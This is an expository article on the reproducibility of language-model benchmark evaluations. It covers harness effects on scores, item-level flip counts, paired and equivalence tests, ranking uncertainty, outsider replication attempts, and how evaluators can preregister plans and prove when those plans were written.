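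Closed models also limit which tests are possible. A good way to test a model's grasp of grammar is to compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and a slightly altered, incorrect one. Researchers can't do this with a service that returns only text. Asking the model which sentence is correct is a different test, and may favour larger models with more training in answering questions.

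Michaelov and colleagues therefore want researchers to use open-weight models wherever possible, and reviewers to treat a failure to address these problems as grounds for rejection. They accept closed models for showing that some system can do a task at all, for producing one-off results that others can verify, such as mathematical proofs, and for studying how commercial products affect people.

The best reply is that archived outputs still support claims about what a model did on a particular date. Suppose a hosted model got 300 of 400 questions right in March, and the evaluator saved every prompt and answer. If the provider retires the model in June, outsiders can still read the questions and rescore the answers. The exception for showing that a system can do a task already covers part of this, since a saved benchmark run shows that the system reached that score at least once.

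An archive can't show whether the model would get the same score today, or why it got that score in March. Once the model is gone, outsiders also can't confirm that the replies came from it, even if the file's hash matches. If another group ran the model in the same period, its results would be better evidence.

Michaelov and colleagues go too far, though, when they say that findings reliably apply only to the particular runs a researcher made. In Zhu and Zhang's replay, the judge chose the same top solution a day later in 95 of 100 cases, so the earlier replies helped predict the later ones. How well they continue to do so depends on the task and on what the provider changes. Their objection is much stronger against claims about why a model behaves as it does, but someone deciding whether to buy the service may not need to know if a good result comes from the model or from the hidden prompt.

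Developers can withdraw open weights, so these don't guarantee a permanent record either. Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording where and when the files were downloaded and, if there is enough storage space, keeping a copy.

### Harnesses and agents

Rerunning an agent evaluation requires the original test setup as well as the model. The setup includes the harness, which gives the agent its tools, controls what it can remember between steps and determines when it stops. It also includes the time limit, the rules on network access and usually a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with its own files and software. A one-hour limit allows fewer steps on a slow machine than on a fast one. If a task depends on live websites, they may change before the rerun, so the evaluator should save copies of the pages where possible.

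Agents can also get different results when nothing in the set-up has changed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, in which agents often succeeded at a task in one run and failed at it in another. An agent with a 70% success rate might fail at the same tasks every time or at different ones in each run, and a single run can't show which. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also recommend rewording the instructions and introducing faults such as timeouts. In their tests, agents often handled technical faults well but failed when the same request was worded differently.

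The harness can greatly change a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts agents in interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% with a set-up adapted to the company's own models. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%. That score also required the adapted set-up, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

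| Model | Standard harness | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Comparing the older model's standard score with the newer model's adapted score gives a gain of 37.3 percentage points, but the gain on the standard harness was only 7.6 points. The adapted set-up leaves almost no room for improvement, because the older model already scored 99.9% with it.

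A harness can't solve the tasks without a capable model, so it makes more sense to treat each score as a result for the two together than to credit the harness for the higher score, as Constantin (2026) does in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The harness also may not explain the whole gap between the scores, because ARC Prize used different reasoning-effort settings for the two GPT-6 Astra runs (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026).

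The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so its scores are better for comparing models, while scores from an adapted harness may come closer to what a model can do with good supporting software. An outsider repeating either test would need the right harness, access to ARC Prize's semi-private tasks and a large budget, since GPT-6 Astra's run on the standard harness cost $26,000.

### Which check is still possible

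The choice of check depends on what is still available. In the table, the outsider has the items and scoring code unless otherwise noted.

| What is still available | Check that remains possible | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights at a known revision, prompts, settings and software versions | Full rerun, perhaps with identical text on the same hardware | Whether the result holds for other items |
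| Open weights, but no record of the revision | Rerun with a stated revision | Whether a different score comes from changed files |
| The same hosted snapshot | Repeated reruns, with dates | Whether the provider changed the serving system |
| Only an alias, or a newer version | A new measurement of the current model | Whether the old score was right |
| No model, but the raw outputs | Rescoring | Whether the model would give those replies again |
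| No model or outputs, but the item scores | Recomputing the total | Whether the grades were right |
| An agent's model, harness and sandbox | Rerun with the same tools, limits and network rules | The effect of any outside websites that have changed |
| An agent's transcripts only | Reading the steps, and rescoring if they include the final result | How often the agent would succeed |
| Only the published total | Replication with another model or new items | Whether the original total was correct |

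An evaluator who uses a hosted model should therefore run at least some items several times while the model is available, and publish every run. After the model is retired, those repeats will be the only direct evidence of how much its scores varied by chance.

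## Deciding whether a rerun agrees with the original

A rerun rarely reproduces the original file exactly, so someone has to decide how much difference still counts as agreement. The answer depends on whether they compare text, scores or rankings, since two runs can contain different text and get the same score, or get different scores and still rank the same model first.

### Outputs, scores and conclusions

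Comparing the outputs character by character is the strictest check. It is useful when the model runs on software designed to give identical replies, because any mismatch then suggests that the set-up changed. Otherwise a mismatch is weak evidence of a change, since rounding differences can alter the wording of a correct answer.

Comparing scores means checking whether the totals differ by more than they usually vary between runs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured this variation for the open model Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They counted flips, items that one run gets right and the other gets wrong. The original run scored 42.43%.

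| What changed in the rerun | Score | Items that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.45% | 1.31% |
| One graphics processor instead of eight | 42.45% | 2.40% |
| A different type of processor | 42.58% | 2.73% |
| Different software for running the model | 42.51% | 2.76% |

In the plain rerun, about 330 questions flipped, but the total moved by only about five because flips in the two directions almost cancelled.

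Scores vary much more on small benchmarks, especially when the model picks its words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine published reasoning models with 20 random seeds each (the starting numbers for the random choices) and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so each right answer adds 3.3 points. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), a small DeepSeek model scored from 18.3% to 36.7% on that competition over 16 seeds. An evaluator and an outsider who each ran the model once could get scores 18 points apart without either making a mistake.

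Comparing conclusions means checking whether the claim based on the scores still holds. If a change in the harness lowers every model's score by three points, the scores no longer match the originals but the ranking stays the same. When two models are half a point apart, their ranking can reverse even if both scores closely match the originals.

### Setting the tolerance before the rerun

The same results can pass or fail depending on the tolerance. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) compared the effect sizes in published studies with those Claude Opus 4.7 got by reanalysing the same data. It measured them in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Of the 169 studies that gave a usable result, 24% came within 0.05 of the original and 50% within 0.20. Someone who chose the tolerance after seeing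 those results could report either percentage as the rate of agreement.

The tolerance should depend on how the score will be used. If a report claims that a model leads its nearest rival by four points, a rerun with a five-point tolerance can't support the claim. A pilot can then test whether the planned number of items and runs is enough to detect a difference that small.

### Pairing the runs item by item

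Suppose the original run got 284 of 400 items right (71.0%) and the rerun got 274 (68.5%). Thirty items flipped from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, for a net loss of 10 items, or 2.5 percentage points.

An evaluator who treats the runs as unrelated samples would combine their separate uncertainties:

√(0.71 × 0.29 / 400 + 0.685 × 0.315 / 400) ≈ 0.032, or about 3.2 points.

But both runs used the same questions, and 350 of the 400 got the same grade both times. Only the flips contribute to the difference. With N items, b flips to wrong and c flips to right, the paired standard error is

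(1/N) × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) = √(50 − 0.25) / 400 ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 points.

There is also an exact test. If nothing has really changed, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Fifty tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about 20% of the time, so this drop could easily be chance. Quinn McNemar published the idea in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version to test whether a model has got worse. A rerun can differ in either direction, so the two-sided version usually fits better.

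Pairing can reveal changes that the usual calculation would miss. When Kübler and colleagues ran part of the Llama model's calculations at 8-bit precision, its score fell by 0.79 points. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance. Treating the runs as unrelated would give a standard error of about 0.44 points, and the drop would not be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

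The pairs have to contain the same questions. In the Entity-Matching benchmark that Batzner and colleagues reran, the official and new files each had 1,000 items with the same identifiers, but none of the prompts matched. HELM had numbered the items by position, so the identifiers stayed the same when the selection changed. Comparing by identifier would have counted flips between unrelated questions, and the count would have looked believable. Batzner and colleagues avoided this by matching items on a hash of the prompt and the reference answer.

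### What the totals leave out

Without item scores, an outsider knows only that the total fell from 284 to 274. Many combinations of flips could have caused that.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Paired standard error | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.8 points | −4.0 to −1.0 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.8 points | −6.0 to +1.0 |
| 126 | 116 | 3.9 points | −10.1 to +5.1 |

These rows show the smallest possible number of flips, the number in the example and the largest possible number. If all ten flips went the same way, chance would be a poor explanation, since ten coin tosses all agree only once in 512 tries. With 242 flips, a net loss of ten would be unremarkable. An outsider can't tell from the totals alone which case applies.

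The number of flips can also show that something changed even when the scores are close. In the example, 12.5% of items flipped, far more than the 1.3% to 2.8% in the Llama reruns. If both runs used temperature zero, the outsider should look for a setting that differs. If the model sampled its words at random, 12.5% may be normal. Kübler and colleagues saw about 20% of items flip between runs on one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3.

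A model can have a high flip rate without scoring worse. A copy of the Llama model with 8-bit weights flipped 8.71% of items and scored almost exactly the same as the original, because nearly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The set-up that lost 0.79 points flipped 9.03%, but more of its flips were from right to wrong.

### "No significant difference" is not agreement

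The 95% interval in the worked example runs from −6.0 to +1.0 points. It includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also includes a loss of five points, which most readers would care about. If a nonsignificant difference counted as agreement, rerunning fewer items would make a score easier to confirm, because the interval would be wider.

An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small. Before the rerun, the evaluator chooses a margin, such as 3 points, and concludes that the runs agree only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The evaluator runs two one-sided tests, one for a drop of more than 3 points and one for a rise of more than 3. With each test at the 5% level, both pass when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3.

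In the example, the 90% interval is −2.5 ± 1.645 × 1.76, or −5.4 to +0.4, so the rerun fails the test. The result is inconclusive because the data show neither a difference nor agreement. A rerun with 11 flips to wrong and 9 to right would have passed, with an interval of −2.3 to +1.3.

Singh gives a formula for planning how many items such a test needs:

n = ((1.645 + z) × √p / m)²,

where p is the expected share of items that flip, m is the margin, and z depends on how likely the evaluator wants the test to pass if the true difference is zero. Singh uses z = 0.84 for an 80% chance. That gives each one-sided test an 80% chance, but both have to pass, which happens only 60% of the time. An 80% chance of passing both requires z = 1.28. With 12.5% of items flipping and a 3-point margin, the evaluator then needs 1,190 items, about three times the 400 in the example.

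The number of items needed depends on how often items flip rather than how hard they are. Compressed models in Singh's collection typically flipped 14.0% of items on MMLU but 4.8% on GPQA, a harder science test. With a 2-point margin and the corrected z, those rates require about 3,000 items for MMLU and 1,000 for GPQA. A plain rerun flips fewer items, so it needs a smaller sample. At the 1.31% rate from the Llama rerun, about 1,100 items would be enough even for a 1-point margin.

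If the benchmark has no more items, an outsider can average several reruns, but the original score still contains the chance variation of a single run. In the 400-item example, even unlimited reruns would lower the standard error only from about 1.8 points to 1.25. An evaluator who publishes several runs at the start therefore makes every later comparison more precise.

Singh also reports real flip counts for Llama-2-7B and a quantised copy of it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Of 1,170 items, 74 flipped, and the copy scored 1.03 points lower, which implies 43 flips from right to wrong and 31 from wrong to right. These counts come from comparing a model with its compressed copy, so they don't measure how much an ordinary rerun would vary. The 90% interval for the score difference is −2.2 to +0.2 points, so the result of an equivalence test depends on the margin. The copy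 fails at 2 points and passes at 3.

Inconclusive results like this are common. In 1,207 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons (71%), the data showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. The counts also imply that 11 comparisons showed both, which can happen when a difference is real but too small to matter.

### What NIST's mixed models add

Flip counts from two runs don't show whether a model is inconsistent on a few questions or on many. With several runs of each item, an evaluator can estimate this. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published as NIST AI 800-3, recommend generalized linear mixed models for the purpose. A simple model of this type is

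log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d,

where p is the chance that a language model answers a question correctly, a is its ability and d is the question's difficulty. The evaluator assumes that the difficulties follow a common distribution, and estimates them together with the abilities.

Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of the same kind. A rerun on the same questions tests benchmark accuracy. The standard error that evaluators usually report is too large for that purpose because it treats the questions as a random sample. The choice of questions adds uncertainty when a replication uses new ones, since it then tests generalized accuracy. In tests with 22 language models and three benchmarks, mixed-effects models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy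 to simpler methods, with narrower intervals.

The statistical models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares two tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. One has questions about small tables of data, and the other has questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The language models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, so a rerun should produce more flips on the logic task despite the similar scores.

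The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, and may be misleading if those assumptions are wrong. Evaluators can check some of them against the data. For a single rerun, counting flips is simpler and assumes less.

### When the claim is a ranking

Many benchmark scores are used to support a claim that one model is better than another. To check that claim, an outsider has to rerun both models, which the original evaluators often didn't do. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight had rerun all the comparison models in one set-up, while 22 had copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports.

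Even with a common set-up, the order at the top may be too uncertain for a rerun to confirm. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) drew 5,000 random subsets of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, ranked 173 leaderboard entries on each subset, and recorded how often each entry took each place. The two entries that shared the lead at 79.2% each came first only about 30% of the time. Thirteen entries fell into the leading group. Their order can't be determined from these tasks, but they may still differ in how good they are.

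The leaders' score is also probably too high, because an entry is more likely to come first if the tasks happen to suit it. Xu and colleagues estimate the excess at 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 rises in the leaderboard's top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

These figures describe what would happen with different tasks of the same kind. A rerun on the same 500 tasks would repeat any luck in the choice of tasks, so it could confirm a score that is too high. A new set of tasks might well put another of the 13 first, and that wouldn't show a mistake in the original evaluation.

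Changing the prompt can reverse a ranking that looks secure. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compared 15 models on ARC, once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with two. Of the 105 pairs of models, 93 kept their order, five reversed and seven were too close to call in at least one set-up. Qwen2.5-0.5B beat Qwen2-0.5B by 6.1 points without examples and lost by 6.9 points with them. Both gaps were well outside the margin of error, so repeating the runs wouldn't remove the reversal. The other four reversals all involved Llama-3.2-3B, so most of the instability may come from how that model handles one of the prompts. Someone rerunning a comparison should keep the original prompt and treat any test with a new one as a replication rather than a rerun.

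### What outsiders have found

Many attempts to check published results fail before anyone can compare scores. Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce 18 studies, but only five ran, and none of those five reproduced fully. The 18 came from a pool of 85 articles from two software-engineering conferences in 2024, and 69 of the 85 used OpenAI's models.

To judge agreement, they ran each study up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached about $500. They used a Bayesian bootstrap, which repeatedly gives the observed results random weights, to estimate the range that contains 95% of results. They counted an original value as likely to be reproducible if it fell inside that range.

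| What the model did | Original values inside the 95% range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Translated code | 0 of 2 | Not reproduced |
| Summarised code | None | Not reproduced |
| Wrote search patterns for text | 5 of 26 | Not reproduced |
| Looked for security flaws | About two thirds | Partly reproduced |
| Parsed log files | 25 of 32 | Partly reproduced |

The reruns of the translation study did not agree with the original. They gave 45.6% to 55.3% success in translating from Python, far below the reported 79.9%. The reruns of the summarising study also changed its conclusion. The new way of writing prompts proposed in that study still beat the older method slightly for Java, but did worse for Python and PHP.

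The criterion's weakness is that it doesn't account for whether a difference matters. If results vary a lot, the range is wide and almost any original value fits. In one set-up of the security study, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82% between runs, so the original 75.2% passed easily. Even a tiny difference can fail when results are stable. One original value in the log-parsing study failed at 0.857 because the lowest rerun gave 0.862. With an equivalence margin of one percentage point, the log-parsing value would probably have passed and the precision figure would probably have failed.

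The failures don't show that the original numbers were wrong, either. In four of the five studies, Angermeir and colleagues ran a model version that differed, or might have differed, from the original, because the original authors hadn't specified the version in their code or that version was no longer current.

Most of the obstacles were ordinary software problems. Among the 18 studies, six had missing files, six had problems with the versions of software they relied on, five had errors in the code, and four had incomplete instructions. Some had several of these problems. Five relied on models that OpenAI had withdrawn, which was the only obstacle specific to commercial language models.

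ACM's badges were a poor guide to which studies would run. Half of the papers with a "Reusable" badge no longer met its requirements about a year later. Of these, four had incomplete files, three didn't work and one had inadequate instructions. Some may have worked when the reviewers tested them, although a preliminary check suggested that most of the files hadn't changed since. Of the five studies that ran, one of the three with an evaluation badge reproduced in part, and so did one of the two without. Five studies are too few to show whether the badge makes a difference to the results.

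The sample is also narrow in that it covers papers from one year, in one field, using one provider's models. Articles from one of the conferences were included only if they had a badge, so their files were probably better than average. The low success rate is therefore a warning about this kind of research rather than an estimate for benchmark scores in general.

*From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) tested the released files of 18 papers that used language models or agents to confirm security flaws. Ten ran to completion, some only after the researchers installed missing software. Fewer may have reproduced the published result, since a run can finish with a different one. As in earlier work, the most common problems were missing lists of required software and dependence on outside services or data.

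Reruns of open models on standard benchmarks were more successful. Batzner and colleagues matched the items in 39 of their 42 comparisons with HELM's public records, and the other three were all on Entity-Matching. Matching items only makes a comparison possible, but it let them trace the larger disagreements to specific causes, such as the empty replies recorded for Pythia. Developers' own reports still rarely include independent results of any kind. Only eight of the 40 in *The novelty exposed* included a third-party evaluation.

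The time available for rerunning an evaluation on hosted models can be very short. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models it named were no longer available in August 2026, about two months after its data were collected. An earlier version of the study had called models from DeepSeek and Zhipu structurally inaccessible, but the saved raw outputs contained five successful runs of Zhipu's GLM. The researchers now think that a time limit in their own software probably cut off the slower models, but they can't confirm this because the models that failed have been retired.

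## Registering an evaluation before it is run

Preregistration guards against unreported analyses, which readers can't detect from released files. The practice comes from fields where data take months to collect. It needs some changes for language models, because an evaluator can privately test a released model before filing the plan, using almost no time or money.

### How results can shape the method

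*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about 30 researcher degrees of freedom in experiments that use language models as participants. Most also exist in benchmark evaluations. The table shows seven, with entries from an invented plan for comparing two models on 400 arithmetic questions.

| Choice | How a result could influence it | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|---|
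| Prompt | Rewording until the expected difference appears | Full text in an attached file |
| Model | Reporting only the models that show the effect | Two dated snapshots, both reported |
| Decoding | Trying other temperatures or seeds | Temperature 0, at most 1,024 tokens |
| Retries | Asking again after an unwelcome reply | Repeat timeouts up to three times, never a completed reply |
| Parsing | Switching extraction rules | Take the last number in the reply |
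| Exclusions | Dropping refusals when they lower the score | Refusals and unreadable replies count as wrong |
| Metric | Computing several and reporting the best | Difference in accuracy, paired by item |

Three options for each of these seven choices would give 2,187 combinations. Vaccaro quotes the economists Horton, Filippas and Manning, who say an experiment with a language model costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. At that rate, someone could try every combination in 18 hours for about $2,200, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit a separate group of participants for each one.

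An evaluator who makes repeated attempts can get a false result without meaning to mislead anyone. Suppose there is no real effect, and each attempt has a 5% chance of passing a significance test. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Attempts that reuse the same questions aren't independent, so the real figure is usually lower, but still well above the 5% that readers assume. Rewording a prompt after a disappointing result can feel like fixing a bug, and the paper may describe only the final wording.

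Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much such choices can matter. It tested for anchoring, a human bias in which seeing a number first pulls an estimate towards it. The simulation combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. Vaccaro computed an anchoring index for each, where zero means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could choose, from the 84 possible sets of three models, one in which all three happened to behave like people, and present their agreement as a robustness check.

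The range probably overstates what an ordinary study could report. Each result comes from one model and one question, and averaging over several questions would remove some of the extremes. Vaccaro offers the simulation only as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models show anchoring.

One exclusion rule reversed a result in *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), which compared how much medical help models give when a case comes from a patient and when it comes from a doctor. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 33.2% of the doctors' questions, almost always because it had used up its 2,048 tokens. If empty replies count as complete failures to help, the model was less helpful to doctors than to patients. If they are excluded, it was more helpful to doctors, by 0.41 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Both rules are defensible, but Gringras had chosen exclusion in the registered plan, so readers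 needn't wonder whether the result influenced the choice.

### What the plan should contain

Vaccaro proposes a template for such plans. Many of its fields cover details that the evaluator will need for the release anyway, such as the exact model versions, the settings and limits, the full prompts, and any judge model's version and prompt. The template adds a rule for cases where judges disagree or refuse.

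The plan also states the main outcome, the statistical test, the rule for interpreting its result, and which analyses are exploratory. An evaluator who wants to show that a finding holds across prompts or models must list them all beforehand and report the results for each. The design can still depend on early results if the plan specifies how. In Vaccaro's example, the evaluator adds 500 tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and switches to harder backup items if it is above 90%.

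The most unusual field is the pilot history, where the evaluator discloses how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they used during development, and whether early results influenced the hypotheses. There is nothing wrong with trying fifteen prompts before registering one, but the evaluator may have kept that prompt because it gave the expected answer. Knowing the number helps readers decide how cautiously to treat the result.

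The evaluator also confirms that data collection hasn't begun. Nobody can check this statement or the pilot history. Vaccaro responds that making a false statement on the public record is riskier than saying nothing, especially if the evaluator later has to share raw outputs and code.

### Testing on a model that doesn't exist yet

A dishonest evaluator could run the whole study on a released model, keep the prompt that gave the desired result, register it, and run the study again with that prompt. The registry's date would be genuine, and the second run would probably agree with the first because it used the same prompt on the same model. Outsiders would have no record of the first run.

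*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a four-step protocol to get around this. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result.

1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
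4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply. It might name the model families and set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and a limit on invalid replies. It should also cover new model families, so that the evaluator can't decide whether to include one after seeing how it performs. On the short form used by the registry AsPredicted, the evaluator must state whether the data already exist. Under this protocol the evaluator can truthfully answer no, because the model that will produce the data isn't available yet.

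Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks that they knew had no effect to find. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so any sizeable share of "AI" labels is false. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Without any intervention, the second day should have fewer calories about half the time. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. Some configurations used leading instructions, and others used different decoding settings or ten items per prompt. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

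| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% |
| Threshold for a false effect | 3% | 53% |
| Usable combinations of model and configuration that reached it | 23 of 197 | 44 of 184 |
| False effects that did not carry over | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |

They also followed their own protocol, registering the plan on 25 March 2026, when 14 of the 20 models were already out. The first eligible model released afterwards was Grok 4.20. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on GPT 5.4, the last model before registration, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the protocol's success rate, six in seven, runs from about 49% to 97%.

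The food-diary result is weak evidence because the threshold was only 53 out of 100. Coin tosses would reach that about 31% of the time, and a significant result would have needed 59. In the published results, 24% of all usable combinations reached the threshold. Among configurations that had reached it on one model, 27% did so again on the next, so an earlier success hardly raised the chance of another. Most of these false effects were probably luck or quirks of a single model. The protocol filters out lucky results, but a rerun with new diaries would also have caught many of them.

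The peer reviews are a better test. Only 12% of combinations reached that threshold, but 26% of the false effects carried over, so some configurations apparently biased several models in the same direction. Putting ten reviews in one prompt gave false effects on three successive releases, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share of "AI" labels was 13%. An evaluator could look for configurations like this, but when Thomas and colleagues simulated someone who always registered the strongest configuration, or the one that had worked most often, the protocol blocked at least 60% of attempts.

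Registering a plan and waiting for a later model didn't make real effects noticeably harder to detect. The wait is also short, with a median of about ten days from a random date to the next eligible release. Waiting without registering wouldn't be enough, because four of the six later models still showed a false effect under at least one configuration, which an evaluator free to search could have found. An evaluator might also register several plans privately and reveal only the one that succeeded, but AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework (OSF), the Center for Open Science's registry, makes every plan public after an embargo.

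The larger limitation is that the protocol suits studies that use a model as a measuring instrument, such as one that labels reviews to estimate what share are AI-written. That share is the same whichever model does the labelling. Many evaluations instead make a claim about one particular model, and a hospital that wants to know whether a certain snapshot gives safe advice learns little from testing its successor. If the effect disappears, the original finding may have been false, or the new model may be different. In these cases the evaluator can keep the model and register before obtaining new questions, for example ones that someone else writes after the plan is public. This filters out prompts that suited the old questions by luck, but a prompt that reliably biases that model would still bias the results.

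### Proving when the plan was written

A registered plan has its full value only if readers can tell that it came before the data. A plan filed later has other, more limited uses. Evaluators often publish a hash of the plan as evidence, but a hash contains no date, so someone could write the plan after seeing the results and still publish a matching hash. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of files, attaches a date to each commit, but the author can set that date to anything. Readers can rely on a date only if someone other than the author recorded it.

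| Record | What it can prove | What readers must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in a public registry | This version existed by the registry's date | That no runs came first and the evaluator followed this version |
| Public commit | The same, if an outside service recorded when it became public | The date inside the commit |
| Hash in a registry, plan published later | The plan existed by the registry's date | The same as for a plan in a registry |
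| Hash published with the results | The plan hasn't changed since someone computed the hash | The date |
| Local file | What the plan contains now | The date, and that nobody has edited it |

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether coding assistants change their manner over long sessions. Its release includes 15 planning documents and a table of hashes. Thirteen documents are marked as locked on dates between 23 and 29 April 2026, and the other two are drafts awaiting a signature. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the hashes show only that the documents are intact, and that the evidence for timing is the dates in the headers. They wrote those headers themselves. Six of the copies prepared for reviewers fail the hash check because they have a placeholder instead of the authors' names, and any edit changes the hash. An evaluator who has to anonymise a plan should publish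 a hash of each version.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) uses a more elaborate lock with the same weakness. Zhang wrote a hash into the header of each plan and marked the commit with a tag. Software recomputes the hash at every later commit and rejects the commit if the plan has changed. If Zhang finds a flaw after the experiments, the correction goes into a new version and the old one stays. This protects well against quietly loosening a grading rule, which is tempting when the rules are in ordinary language. But Zhang controls the repository and the software that checks it, so the lock proves the plan's date only if outsiders could see the tag before the runs.

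In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) had groups of 32 language-model agents debate whether a statement was true. Fukushima saved the predictions with timestamps and hashes, but describes them as "local records, not a third-party registry". One prediction was that a group could no longer settle on the wrong answer once each agent read fewer than about 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. That prediction failed. In 1,414 debates, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point, even when three quarters of the agents began with the right answer.

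The prediction's failure makes the local record more believable, since few people would backdate a wrong prediction. Fukushima also recorded three rival explanations for the agents' errors before a follow-up experiment, and the results clearly favoured one of them. An outside timestamp would have been more useful for that record, because readers have less reason to trust the date of a prediction that came true.

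A registry can also hold the wrong document. In *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, Cochran (2026) tested whether an AI agent could answer questions just as well and more cheaply from a reorganised set of 709 pages. Cochran locked the plan in a private repository on 3 July 2026, but uploaded an old draft by mistake when registering it with OSF the same day. OSF doesn't allow changes to a registration, so the draft is still there. It specifies three repetitions of each test, or 1,440 runs, whereas the locked plan specifies two, or 960.

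The two documents have the same hypotheses, statistical model and margin for deciding that quality had held up, so the registry still protects the main test. But the registry can't show that Cochran settled on two repetitions before seeing any results. Cochran points out that fewer runs make the test harder to pass. That is true on average, but someone who stopped early because the results looked good would also have fewer runs. The runs took place on 3 and 4 July, so the registration date alone doesn't show whether registration came before them. An evaluator can easily avoid both problems by downloading the registry's copy after registering, comparing its hash with that of the plan in use, and only then starting the first run and noting the time.

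### Reporting departures from the plan

Few evaluations go exactly to plan, and a departure does less harm when readers know about it. IatroBench's registered plan excluded pilot data from its main analyses, but Gringras used the data and reports this as a deviation. Of the 785 scores in the study's more detailed grading, 540 (69%) came from a pilot. Pilots help to shape the test, so a design can fit its pilot data better than it fits new data. Gringras also didn't keep the full grading records for the other 245 scores. The omission scores are still available, so readers can recompute the main comparison between patients and doctors, but not every other result.

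In that detailed grading, five models withheld more from patients than from doctors, by an average of 0.38 points. With a second judge model, the difference was 0.22 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.36). The direction therefore doesn't depend on one judge, but the pilot data are a reason for caution about the larger figure.

Cochran planned to have a human grade 15% of the answers as a check on the judge model. If agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was below 0.60, Cochran would revise the grading instructions and have every answer graded again. Kappa was 0.23, but Cochran departed from this rule, keeping the original grades and running extra analyses. Cochran justified this by saying that the judge didn't know which version of the pages had produced each answer. Blinding the judge in this way prevents favouritism but doesn't make the grades accurate. Inaccurate grades can hide a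 difference between versions, and the study's main conclusion was that the versions were alike. On correctness and completeness alone, the reorganised version scored slightly but significantly worse.

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) report four registered studies of software that automatically searches for a better harness. The fourth tested whether searching on a set of questions with unbalanced answers makes the model neglect the rarer answer. They registered it with OSF on 3 November 2026, but failed to commit certain hashes of the model's inputs before the first replication call. They therefore present all of that study's results as descriptive, including the finding that, in all four comparisons, models recognised the rarer answer less often after a search on an 80:20 set than after one on a 50:50 set.

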